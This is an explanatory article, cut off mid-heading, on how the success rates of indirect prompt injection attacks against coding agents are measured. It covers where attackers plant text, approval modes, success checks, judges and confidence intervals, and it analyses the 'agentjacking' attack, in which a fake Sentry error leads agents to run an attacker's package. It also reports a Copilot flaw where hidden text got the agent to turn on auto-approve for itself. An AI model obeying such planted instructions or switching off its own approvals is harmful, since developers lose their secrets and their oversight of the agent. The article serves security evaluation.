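# Measuring how often injection attacks succeed against coding agents: controlled tests and autonomous operation

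## What is an injection attack on a coding agent, and who sets the agent to work?

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, edit code and run commands. Programmers use agents such as Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, GitHub Copilot and Cursor to fix bugs, write tests and maintain projects. Much of what an agent reads comes from people the programmer has never met, so an attacker can write instructions into a bug report, a file or a log that the agent will read while doing somebody else's task. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It is "indirect" because the attacker doesn't type into the agent's own input box. The payload is the planted text or code meant to change the agent's behaviour.

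Researchers stage injection attacks in controlled tests and report how often they succeed. In most of these tests, somebody acts as a developer at the keyboard, although many agents now work with no developer present.

### One session, step by step

A model on its own only produces text. The software around it, the harness, supplies its tools, its context (the text it has to work from) and its permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a session in which a developer asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to the README, the file that introduces a project. The harness combines the request, some standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working folder into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model can reply with a final message or a request to use a tool. Here it requests a command that prints the README. The harness runs the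 command, adds the output to the prompt and sends it to the model again. Now that the README is in its context, the model might request an edit or look at another file. This repeats until the model replies with a message and no tool request, and control returns to the developer.

A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same cycle into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Verification usually means running something, such as the project's tests, and the output also goes into the prompt.

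The prompt also grows at each step, because each new query contains the whole previous prompt. A sentence that entered at the third step is still there at the fortieth, unless the harness has replaced the conversation with a shorter version to save space. A planted instruction that the agent reads once may therefore stay in the prompt for many later steps.

### Instructions and data in one stream

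In Bolin's example, the developer's request and the contents of the README end up in the same prompt, a weakness that injection exploits. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a "unified input" that combines trusted instructions with task data. CAISI regards the attack as the latest form of an old security problem, in which a system does not clearly separate its own instructions from outside data. According to *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), everything reaches the assistant as a single stream of tokens (the numbered fragments into which a model's text is cut), with no structural boundary between trusted and untrusted content.

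A coding agent's input can label instructions and data differently, but the labels don't force the model to treat them differently. Codex gives every item in its initial prompt a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority), and when it reads a README, the text is marked as tool output. But these labels are part of the same input as everything else. A conventional program can refuse to execute anything stored as data, whereas a language model has only a tendency, learned in training, to give some items more weight than others. Researchers therefore have to measure how strong that tendency is.

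Having the agent ignore every instruction it finds in a file would not help either, because project files contain many instructions it ought to follow, such as how to install the software or which command runs the tests. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents*, published in June 2026, describes a demonstration in which the repository (the project's store of files and their history) contained no malicious code. Ordinary-looking setup notes and an error message were enough to lead an agent such as Claude Code to run something harmful from outside the repository. A cooperative human programmer might well have taken the same steps.

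### Where outsiders can write

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) grades attackers by what they can control. The least capable can only post content in issues (the bug reports and requests attached to a project), pull requests (proposed changes to its code), documentation and web pages. On a public project, almost anyone with an account can open an issue, and an agent can read a pull request before any maintainer has accepted it. A more capable attacker publishes things that developers install or connect to.

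A repository's README, code comments and dependency manifest (the list of outside software the project relies on) can all carry a payload. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 flaw in the Windsurf editor that allowed even a file name to carry one. Dependencies bring in their own documentation and error messages, which can also contain payloads. So can error logs, because a program that fails on a stranger's input will often copy that input into its log.

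Rule files and skill files exist to instruct the agent. Developers download them to teach it a coding style or a procedure, and Cursor, in versions up to 1.7, loaded a project's rule files automatically. A filter that looks for text addressed to the agent cannot separate injected instructions in these files from legitimate ones.

Other material comes from outside the repository, much of it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* defines MCP as an open standard for connecting data sources to AI tools. A developer exposes data through an MCP server, and an application such as a coding agent connects to it as a client. A server can also offer ready-made prompts and tools, which are functions that the agent can call. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development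 kits, four times the level at the start of the year.

Text from an MCP server can enter the prompt in two ways. Codex puts each tool's description into the prompt before the agent calls any tool, so a malicious server can insert text there. Even a trustworthy server can pass on harmful text in a tool's output, such as an issue or log entry that a stranger wrote. Bolin adds that the Codex sandbox, which limits what commands can access, does not cover tools from MCP servers, which must enforce their own limits.

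Planted text has no effect until an agent is exposed to it, meaning that the text enters the agent's context. How exposure happens depends on where the text is planted. A rule file may load automatically. An issue may sit in a long list until a developer, a program or another agent directs the coding agent to it.

### From the developer's keyboard to unattended work

Coding agents work with very different amounts of human involvement. Four settings mark out the range:

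| Setting | What starts the run | Who or what approves actions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer asks and approves | A developer's request | The developer, command by command | Claude Code in Manual mode |
| Developer asks, auto-approve is on | A developer's request | A second model, fixed rules or nobody | Claude Code in auto mode |
| An event starts the agent | A new issue, for example | Limits fixed in advance; a person may review the finished work | GitHub Agentic Workflows |
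| Long unattended run | A schedule or another agent | A second model, fixed rules or nobody | An hourly routine that handles bug reports |

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code in Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Auto-approve means any setting that lets the agent run some or all commands without asking a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews actions instead, while bypassPermissions mode drops nearly all checks. In the default preset described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs commands freely inside the project folder and asks before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. A developer can send those requests to a reviewer agent or turn them off.

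Auto-approval is now an ordinary way to run a coding agent. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, and from version 2.1.283 it is the built-in starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Users had already been moving toward auto-approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in an Anthropic study of February 2026, new users fully auto-approved about 20% of sessions and experienced users did so more often.

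Even when a setting requires developers to approve each command, many seem not to check the commands carefully, though the evidence is limited. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. The paper also describes a more informative experiment, in which a research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command, and 143 of 1,053 paid testers stopped it. However, the testers were working in a mock environment with nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic published the result in support of its own automatic reviewer.

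In settings without a developer, something else has to start the run. GitHub (2026) released Agentic Workflows as a technical preview in February. A project's owner writes instructions in plain language, and a coding agent carries them out when someone opens an issue or a pull request, at set times, or on a command in a comment. GitHub suggests uses such as sorting incoming issues and investigating failed automated tests. Unless the owner has restricted who can trigger the workflow, an outsider who opens an issue may both start the run and supply the text the agent reads. To compensate, GitHub limits the agent's powers. The agent has read-only access by default, works inside a firewalled container, and can write only through channels the owner has declared, after an automated scan of what it proposes.

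An event or a schedule can also set agents to work. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* has a category for work triggered this way, "with no human in real time", and its example is a routine that checks a feedback channel for bug reports every hour. Several agents sort each report, fix the bug and review the fix, and auto mode lets the routine run without stopping to ask for permission. If customers or other outsiders write those reports, the agents read outsiders' text every hour without a developer choosing which reports to open. One agent's output also becomes another's input, and Anthropic has the auto-mode classifier review messages between agents for that or a similar reason.

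The table covers two variables, who starts the run and who approves its actions, and they can vary independently. A developer can type a request and let the agent proceed with every check bypassed. If a script starts Claude Code with nobody present, the harness, from version 2.1.302, by default refuses any action that needs approval unless a rule or program set up beforehand has approved it. An attacker can do less in such a run than in a session whose owner approves everything. Autonomous operation, in the strict sense, requires both that an event, a schedule or another agent starts the run and that no person approves each step.

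OpenAI separates approval from what the agent is technically able to do. Two agents with the same starter and the same approver can still differ in whether an injected command reaches the network. The settings can also change during a run. Liu and colleagues describe a 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot where text hidden in source files could get the agent to turn on auto-approve for itself.

### The rate, and whether it travels

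An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials in which the attacker achieved a defined goal. In each of CAISI's trials, an agent receives a legitimate task and encounters data containing an attack. CAISI counts the agent as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task. Liu and colleagues test coding assistants in a similar way. Their test framework loads a poisoned rule file, gives the assistant a normal coding task and records the commands it executes. Both are developer-triggered tests, meaning that a scripted or real request from a developer leads the agent to the planted text.

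Such a test measures the success rate at one point in the range. A rate measured with a researcher playing the developer may not apply to an agent that runs overnight after a stranger's bug report triggers it.

There is some direct evidence that an attack success rate measured under one approval setting does not simply carry over to another. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each against agents in the versions current on July 17, 2026. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex v0.144.5, the attacks succeeded in 5.83% of trials when the reviewer agent handled approvals and in 19.03%, about three times as often, in Full Access mode. However, Full Access removes the sandbox along with the approvals, so the gap can't be attributed to the reviewer alone. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI had since released a new version of that reviewer.

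In Claude Code v2.1.205, attacks on Anthropic's own models succeeded too rarely for the approval setting to make much visible difference. The average success rate was 0.09% in bypassPermissions mode, and no attacks succeeded in auto mode against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The attacks had been tuned on an older Claude model, and Anthropic paid for the test, which included a competitor. The published comparison covers only approval settings and includes no trials in which an event or a schedule starts the agent.

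## How is an attack success rate calculated?

To calculate an ASR, researchers divide the number of successful attacks by the number of trials, so 12 successes in 100 runs give an ASR of 12%. However, researchers differ on what makes a run successful and which runs to count. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of probability. Their examples are jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a chatbot to break its own rules, but the argument applies equally to injection attacks.

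### Choosing a success check

Suppose a payload tells a coding agent to run a command that would send a password to an outside server. The loosest check counts the attack as successful if the agent writes that it intends to run the command. A stricter check requires the agent to request the command, the next requires the command to run, and the strictest requires the password to reach the server. Some attacks fail at each step, so the same runs produce a lower success rate under a stricter check. *MIRAGE* (2026), a study of web agents, reports separate rates for the first two steps, one for how often the agent's text describes the attacker's target action and one for how often the agent selects that action.

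An attack success rate can vary several times over depending on what counts as success. WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, measures success at two levels. According to *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), an attack succeeds at the intermediate level if it diverts the agent at any point, and end to end if the agent completes the attacker's task. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) reports the results of WASP-style attacks on agents built on three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Without the proposed defence, intermediate rates reached 52.8% and no end-to-end rate exceeded 5.6%, so for at least one agent the intermediate rate was more than nine times the end-to-end rate.

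*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses only the intermediate check, as a precaution, and reports rates of 36.1% to 61.1% for undefended agents on WASP's imitation of Reddit. The rate of completed attacks is probably much lower. A similar drop appears when an attacker directly asks a coding agent for malicious code. In *Breaking the Code*, Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that older models complied with 61% of such requests, but only 27% led to harmful code that ran.

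The right check depends on what the researchers want to know. A requested command is evidence about the model, but whether a password reaches a server also depends on the harness, because a sandbox could block the command. Inspect Evals' *CodeIPI*, a 2026 test of bug-fixing agents, blocks all network access, so no secret can leave and it has to count attempts. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) planted code in 20 real repositories and counted a success only when a mock server inside the test environment received a request containing a secret planted before the run.

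*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) scores only the single model turn after the payload. The attack succeeds if the model's tool call matches the attacker's target almost exactly, in both tool name and arguments. The call doesn't need to be executed, so each attempt takes little compute. However, this check can't show whether a harness would have permitted the call, and it misses cases where the agent follows the injected instructions a few turns later.

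### Where checks and judges go wrong

Even a clearly defined check can measure the wrong thing. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) scored attacks on three small chatbots with a keyword check that counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. For attacks that translated the request into a less common language, the success rate was 96.0% by that check but 2.7% according to a language model acting as judge. The researchers reviewed 50 final responses from one of the chatbots and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

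Tests of coding agents usually rely on stronger evidence, such as commands, files and network traffic, but these checks can also be wrong. CodeIPI plants canaries, which are unique secret values that should never appear in the agent's work, and compares files before and after the run. Its published rates date from 9 April 2026 and may leave out some leaks, because the canary check did not search tool results until the maintainers corrected it on 14 April. The file comparison could instead count attacks that did not succeed, because it flags any change to certain files, including the project's list of dependencies, which an agent might edit for a legitimate reason.

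A mock server produces few false alarms, but it would miss a secret sent in a form it can't detect. A network fault would also make a successful attack look like a failure.

A check can also count an action as a successful attack when it isn't one. Agent Security Bench, an older benchmark, counts any call to one of the attacker's tools as a success, although several of those tools do nothing harmful. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a defence on this benchmark with GPT-4o and still measured an ASR of 16.33%, which they attribute to this rule. A model might also have behaved the same way without an attack, so *Confidently Wrong* (2026) runs the same model on clean documents and subtracts that baseline. Few other studies described here report such a baseline, though a coding agent can easily install a package or contact a server without any payload.

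When a check requires interpretation, researchers often give the record of the run to a model judge, whose instructions then become part of the definition of success. *Divide and Inject* (2026) instructs its judge to count an attack as successful only if the agent acts on the malicious content rather than just reading it, but that content needs only to be clearly related to the attacker's request.

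Two judges can score the same runs differently. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), two judges scored the same 14,560 runs and found similar rates of full success, 5.6% and 5.3%, but different rates of partial compliance, 2.0% and 7.3%. A single rate that included partial compliance would be 7.6% or 12.6%, depending on the judge. The full-success rates are based on totals, so the judges may still have disagreed about which runs succeeded.

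One remedy is to narrow the judge's task. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) uses code to extract the relevant field from the agent's output, then has the judge answer one yes-or-no question about it. Human annotators agreed with the automatic scores in 97.2% of sampled judgments.

That sounds reassuring, but how much an error rate matters depends on how rare successful attacks are. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation for a single try:

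measured ASR = TPR × true ASR + FPR × (1 − true ASR)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it labels as successes. If the true ASR is 1% and the judge has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 2%, the measured ASR is 0.95% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%, nearly three times the true value. Most of the measured successes would be false positives. With the same judge, a true ASR of 50% would be measured as 48.5%, which is much less distorted.

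The judge's errors can also favour one agent over another. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because it makes different kinds of error on each, the measured rates are 60% and 46%. A study that compares agents should therefore check its judge separately on each agent.

### Choosing the denominator

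Researchers can divide by several things, and each gives an answer to a different question:

| Denominator | What the rate estimates |
|---|---|
| All trials | How often a run in this test ends in a successful attack |
| Trials in which the agent read the payload | How often the attack succeeds after exposure |
| All payloads | What share of the planted texts work at least once |
| All scenarios | In what share of situations some attempt works |
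| All attackers | What share of the people attacking succeed at least once |

Dividing successes by all trials is simple, but it may count trials that never tested the agent's resistance because the agent crashed, ran out of time or produced a tool call that the harness couldn't read. *Heads of Security* (2026) distinguishes two rates for InjecAgent, a benchmark of simulated tool calls. "ASR-all" divides successes by all cases, so an invalid output counts as a failed attack, while "ASR-valid" divides by valid outputs only. One published defence has an ASR of 0.5% under an evaluation set-up that also impairs the model's ability to call tools. Most attacks will fail against a model that can't call tools properly, so the low rate doesn't establish that the defence works.

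Dividing only by trials in which the agent read the payload mostly solves this for planted instructions, but it can miss successes when the payload is planted code. Zhu and colleagues asked Codex v0.130.0 with GPT-5.4 to run projects' tests, with the payload hidden in a test file. In the setting without extra rules or skills, the attack succeeded in 44.7% of 159 trials. The agent read the poisoned file in 72.3% of the trials, and the attack succeeded in 51.3% of those. These percentages imply that about 12 of the 71 successes came from trials in which the agent never read the file. Running the tests can execute the planted code even if the model hasn't looked at it, so a rate restricted to trials in which the agent read the file would leave out those 12 successes.

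With the remaining denominators, several trials count as one result. The *Agent Swarms* study divides by scenarios, so a scenario counts as a success if any payload works in it, however many others fail. Chouldechova and colleagues consider the term "attack success rate" misleading because in jailbreak research it usually describes the share of attackers' goals met, not the share of attacks that worked. They cite a comparison in which one method scored 89% with 392 tries at each goal, while another scored 31% with one try at each.

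A contest for human attackers could use the number of participants as the denominator. If 10 of 40 participants got an agent to leak a secret, the success rate would be 25%, even if most of those 10 failed hundreds of times first. This rate depends on the participants' skill and patience as much as on the agent's resistance.

### The same 100 trials with four rates

An invented example shows how much these choices can change a result. A team builds ten scenarios, each combining one repository, one task and one payload, and runs an agent ten times in each. The agent reads the payload in 80 of the 100 trials. In 30 of those, it then asks to run the attacker's command. The harness blocks ten of these requests and runs the other 20, and the secret reaches the test server in 12 trials. The 12 successes come from four scenarios, which have six, three, two and one.

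| Success check | Denominator | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent requests the command | All trials | 30 ÷ 100 | 30% |
| The secret reaches the server | All trials | 12 ÷ 100 | 12% |
| The secret reaches the server | Trials in which the agent read the payload | 12 ÷ 80 | 15% |
| The secret reaches the server at least once | All scenarios | 4 ÷ 10 | 40% |

All four rates are correct. The highest uses the strictest check, so a strict definition of success doesn't guarantee a low rate. The agent's vendor could publish 12% and a critic 40% from the same log files, and a reader who saw only those percentages might think the two had tested different agents.

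### From the rate to harm in one session

An ASR covers only part of the path to actual harm. For a planted instruction, the probability of harm in one session is a product of four factors:

P(harm) = P(exposure) × P(obeys | exposure) × P(action permitted | obeys) × P(damage | action)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second factor is the probability that an exposed agent obeys the injected instruction. The third accounts for approvals, sandboxes and other limits on what the agent can do. The last accounts for actions that run but do no harm, perhaps because the password the agent sends has expired.

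In the invented trials, the agent was exposed to the injection in 80 of 100 runs and obeyed it in 30 of those. The harness permitted 20 of the 30 commands, and 12 of those 20 delivered the secret to the test server. The trials use this delivery as a stand-in for damage. Multiplying the four rates (0.80 × 0.375 × 0.667 × 0.60) gives 0.12, the 12% in the table.

Real use would most obviously change the first factor, exposure, which a developer-triggered test usually fixes at or near 1 by design. In the original WASP task, an agent had to post a specified comment on an issue, which it could do without reading the issue's description, where the payload was. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) rewrote the task so that the right comment depended on the description. This is sensible if the aim is to measure obedience, since a run in which the agent never sees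 the payload can't show whether it would obey. But the resulting rate is then conditional on exposure, even if it isn't labeled that way when published.

Many tests also fix the third factor at 1. Zhu and colleagues let agents perform every operation without approval and list other permission modes as future work. The fourth factor is usually 1 by definition, because the test counts any delivered secret, or even any attempt, as the harm. The success rate in such tests is therefore mainly the probability that an exposed agent obeys.

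If only one real session in 100 met such a payload and the other factors stayed as they were in the invented test, the probability of harm would be 0.01 × 0.375 × 0.667 × 0.60, or 0.15% per session. Over 1,000 sessions, that would be one or two incidents on average. However, the other factors might change too, because each one depends on everything before it. Multiplying an exposure rate from one study by an obedience rate from another is therefore safe only if the studies cover similar agents, tasks and payloads. Planted code can also bypass the first two factors, as it did in the 12 trials where Codex had never read the file.

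### Several tries

Attackers can often try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the probability that all k tries fail. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries, although the chance on each try is still 1%.

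The formula holds for a fixed p. An ASR is normally an average over scenarios with different values of p, and putting that average into the formula gives too high an answer. Suppose the attack works half the time in two of ten scenarios and once in 1,000 tries in the other eight. The average is about 10%, so the formula gives about 65% for ten tries. But ten tries are almost certain to succeed in the two easy scenarios (99.9%) and succeed only about 1% of the time in the eight hard ones, so the true average is about 21%. Extra tries add little because the attack usually succeeds within the first few tries in the easy scenarios and rarely succeeds even after ten in the hard ones.

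In CAISI's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published in January 2025, 25 attempts raised the average attack success rate from 57% to 80%, whereas the formula predicts nearly 100%.

Conversely, two agents with the same single-try rate can differ greatly under repeated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this when they varied the randomness of an older chatbot's responses. The single-try rate stayed near 20% in most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with the randomness, because more requests had gone from almost no chance of success to a small one. Studies therefore have to publish results by scenario for readers to predict the effect of many tries, since the average doesn't show how much the rates vary between scenarios.

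Repeated tries also increase the effect of a judge's mistakes, because one false positive among many responses is enough to record a success. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 100 times each, without changing them. The keyword check recorded at least one success for every request, but a response selector combined with a model judge recorded one for only half.

### Chance and the size of the sample

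An attack success rate measured from a limited number of trials is uncertain, even if the success check makes no errors. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The simplest method calculates the range as p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the measured rate and n is the number of trials. This method works badly for small samples and low rates. If no attacks succeed, for example, it gives a range from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the true rate is certain to be zero.

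The Wilson interval avoids this. Its limits, with z = 1.96, are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The extra terms pull the middle of the interval slightly toward 50% and keep its width above zero. For 12 successes in 100 trials, the interval runs from 7.0% to 19.8%. CodeIPI has only 35 trials with a payload, so an agent that obeys five of them has a rate of 14% and an interval from about 6% to 29%.

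When no attack succeeds in n trials, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the true success rate at about 3/n. This approximates the rate p at which there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no successes, found by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Zero successes in 100 trials are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The Wilson limit is a little higher because its two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% on each side. For zero successes in 160 trials, Zhu and colleagues report an upper limit of 2.3%, whereas the rule of three gives 1.9%.

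Published rates of zero often lack an upper limit on the true rate. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports an ASR of 0.00% for a modified version of Llama 3.1 8B, without the interval it gives for its other rates. Those rates are consistent with a sample of 330 trials. If that was the sample size, zero successes would allow a true rate as high as about 0.9%, which is the rate reported for the other modified version in the same comparison.

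All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, but trials that share a repository, a task or a payload are not independent. If a project's unusual build process keeps the payload from running, its trials will tend to fail together, and the tenth adds little information to the first nine. *AgentDojo* (2024), for example, builds 629 security cases from 97 user tasks, so many cases share a task.

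Statisticians describe the loss of information with a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per group and ρ measures how similar results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the total number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would provide the same information.

Zhu and colleagues ran 1,920 trials on only 20 repositories. Across all prompts and settings, the test-running task had 480 trials, 24 per repository, and an ASR of 45.5%, with an interval from 41.1% to 50.0%. They present such narrow intervals as evidence of stable results, but they don't group trials by repository in either the intervals or their regression. If the correlation between trials on the same repository (ρ) were 0.1, an illustrative value, the design effect would be 3.3, and the 480 trials would provide about as much information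 as 145 independent ones. The margin of error would grow from roughly 4 percentage points to 8.

Their comparisons between tasks are probably more reliable than this suggests, because every task ran on every repository and a repository's peculiarities partly cancel out. It is much less certain how well the rate applies to a repository outside the twenty tested. All the trials also use one payload, in two layouts, so no interval calculated from them can show how much the rate would vary with other payloads.

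The same correction applies to the zeros for Claude Code's auto mode in the Trajectory Labs test, which ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. The upper limit would be about 0.4% if all 720 runs were independent, but about 4% if the ten runs of a scenario always came out alike, because there would then be only 72 independent results. The true limit is presumably between these, and it applies only to scenarios like those in the test.

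### Alerts and the user's own task

An attack can fail because the agent recognised it or because the agent never reached the relevant step. ASR counts both as failed attacks. The alert rate, the share of trials in which the agent warns the user about the planted content, helps to distinguish them. In CodeIPI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the payload in 88.6% of 35 trials but explicitly flagged it in only one. In the *DeepSeek Harness* study, one judge found an explicit refusal in 68.4% of runs. In another 21.6%, the planted content reached the model, but the attack did not succeed even partly.

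An alert doesn't mean that the attack failed. When Zhu and colleagues gave Codex with GPT-5.4 a set of skills and security rules, its alert rate was 14.8%, compared with 10.5% without them. The attack success rate was nearly the same, at 22.3% with them and 22.6% without. They explain that the warning often came too late to stop the payload. Reporting only the alert rates would therefore have overstated how much the skills and rules improved security.

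Alert rates usually depend on a model judge as well. Zhu and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 192 trials and found three false alerts and three missed ones. These errors cancelled out, so the judge and the human labels each gave a total of 20 alerts. The errors might not cancel out if the agent's warnings were vaguer.

ASR should also be reported with the share of trials in which the agent completes the user's own task, because an agent that does nothing has an ASR of zero. In CodeIPI, two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both resisted 85.7% of payloads, but GPT-4o completed 73.3% of its tasks and GPT-4o-mini only 44.4%. Some of the smaller model's resistance may be due to incompetence. The unmodified Llama 3.1 8B looks similar in the *System Prompt Robustness* study, where it had an ASR of 4.24% and completed about a quarter of user tasks under attack.

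Evaluations of a defence should report benign utility, the share of tasks the agent completes with no attack present, alongside the ASR. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report it separately from utility under attack. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an injection detector cut the ASR from 57.7% to 8.0% but also halved benign utility, from 83.0% to 41.5%. In the *Compile-Then-Execute* study, two web agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had an ASR of 0% on one site, but the one with the proposed defence completed only 61.1% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 91.7% for the other.

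An attack can succeed without disturbing the user's work, so separate averages for attack success and task completion don't show how often both happen in the same trial. Zhu and colleagues therefore calculate a "safe-useful rate", the share of trials in which the agent completes the task and the attack fails. For the test-running task with GPT-5.4, they report that the agent completed the task in 68.7% of trials, but that only 34.9% of trials were both safe and useful. In roughly half of the trials where the agent completed the task, the secret had therefore also left the machine. The exact share is doubtful, since the paper gives completion rates of both 64.3% and 36.8% for what appears to be the same configuration of Codex.

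## What does the 85% figure from the "agentjacking" study measure?

In June 2026, news sites said that a fake error report could hijack a coding agent 85% of the time. The figure comes from Tenet Security, a start-up that developed the attack and named it "agentjacking". Tenet also sells protection against such attacks. It raised $6 million to launch a product that predicts and blocks harmful actions by agents, according to OECD's *Tenet Security Launches to Prevent Malicious AI Agent Actions in Enterprises* (2026).

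The attack goes through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. A website that uses Sentry includes a public key in its code so that visitors' browsers can report errors, and anyone who copies the key can also send reports. In Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), the researchers submit a fake error containing a suggested fix, formatted like Sentry's own guidance.

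As The Hacker News (2026) describes it, agentjacking starts only when a developer asks an agent to deal with open errors, with a request such as "fix unresolved Sentry issues". The agent fetches the errors through Sentry's MCP server, reads the fake fix and runs the command in it. The command downloads a test package that Tenet controls and runs it with the developer's privileges.

### Three numbers that count different things

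Most reports of the study give three figures close together, and it is easy to read them as parts of one calculation.

| Figure | What it counts | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | Successful attacks in controlled tests | The number of trials and the conditions |
| 100 or more | Agents, or organisations whose agents, ran the test package | Agents that read the fake error and did not run the package |
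| 2,388 | Organisations with a public key that an attacker could use | Whether the organisation has an agent that reads its Sentry errors |

HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code* reports that Tenet found the 2,388 organisations by passive methods such as searching public code. An exposed key doesn't show that anybody at the organisation has connected a coding agent to Sentry, so dividing the 100 successes by 2,388, which gives about 4%, doesn't measure the success rate in the field. The published accounts also don't give the number of organisations that received a fake error. The rate would be 83% if agents at 120 organisations read one, and 10% if agents at 1,000 did.

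We can't estimate how many organisations an attacker could have hijacked by taking 85% of the 2,388 on the list. That calculation, which gives about 2,030, assumes that every organisation has a suitable agent, that someone asks it about the errors, and that it then behaves as it did in Tenet's tests. The 100 successes imply about 118 attempts only if they came from the same trials as the 85% figure.

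Tenet's method in the field probably could not have supplied the missing denominator, the number of agents exposed to the fake errors. According to HEAL Security, the package sent a report to a Tenet server when it ran. Tenet would have received no report from an agent that read the fake error and ignored it, or from one that never opened it. Sentry might be able to count how often its MCP server delivered the fake errors, which would approximate the number of exposures, but none of the accounts includes that count.

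The figure of 100 is also ambiguous. Tenet's summary gives "100+ agents", whereas Hackread's *Agentjacking* gives more than 100 organisations. The two counts could differ because one company may run many agents. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* reports that over 100 agents "were found to be vulnerable including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor", which a reader could easily take to mean 100 different products.

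A report from the package doesn't by itself prove that an agent ran it, either. A developer could have run the suggested command by hand, or a security scanner could have run the package automatically. Tenet describes the cases as confirmed agent execution, and the details the package collected about each machine may have helped confirm them. The accounts don't explain how Tenet ruled out the alternatives.

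### Several agents or Claude Code alone?

Reports conflict on which agents the 85% covers. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* gives it as the rate across the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* names the same three, and HEAL Security calls the 85% an overall rate across leading agents. But Callahan's *Agentjacking* (2026) reports an 85% rate against Claude Code and counts the 100 agents separately, "across various validation waves". The summary at the top of Tenet's post gives the 100 agents and the 2,388 organisations but no success rate, so it doesn't resolve the conflict.

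The 85% figure probably covers several agents. More outlets describe it that way, but they all rely on Tenet, so they don't independently confirm it. The article that describes it differently is bylined to a "Forkast mind", apparently an automated writer. Still, that article makes a distinction that the others leave unclear, and nothing in the coverage rules out its reading.

Even if the majority is right, an overall rate is little help in judging any one agent. If attacks succeeded against three agents at rates of 70%, 85% and 100%, the average would be 85%, the same as if they succeeded at 85% against each. A developer choosing between the agents would need the separate rates.

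The reports also disagree about what the figure of 100 counts. The Hacker News says Tenet tested the attack "in a controlled manner against over 100 organizations" and succeeded 85% of the time, so the 100 organisations are those it attacked. The essay *Agentjacking* (2026) similarly says 85% of attempts succeeded in tests on over 100 agent instances. In Hackread's account, the 100 organisations are the ones where the attack worked. The same number can't be both the total and the successes if 15% of attempts failed.

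The way Tenet detected successes makes it more likely that the 85% comes from a separate set of trials. Tenet needed to count failures to calculate a rate, but the package reported only successes. Tenet could have counted failures by running the agents itself or watching someone else run them, but it probably couldn't watch at most of the organisations. Its summary doesn't mention their consent, and HEAL Security reports that the package labelled its traffic as a responsible-disclosure security scan, a label that would be most useful to people who didn't know about the test.

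### The conditions behind the rate

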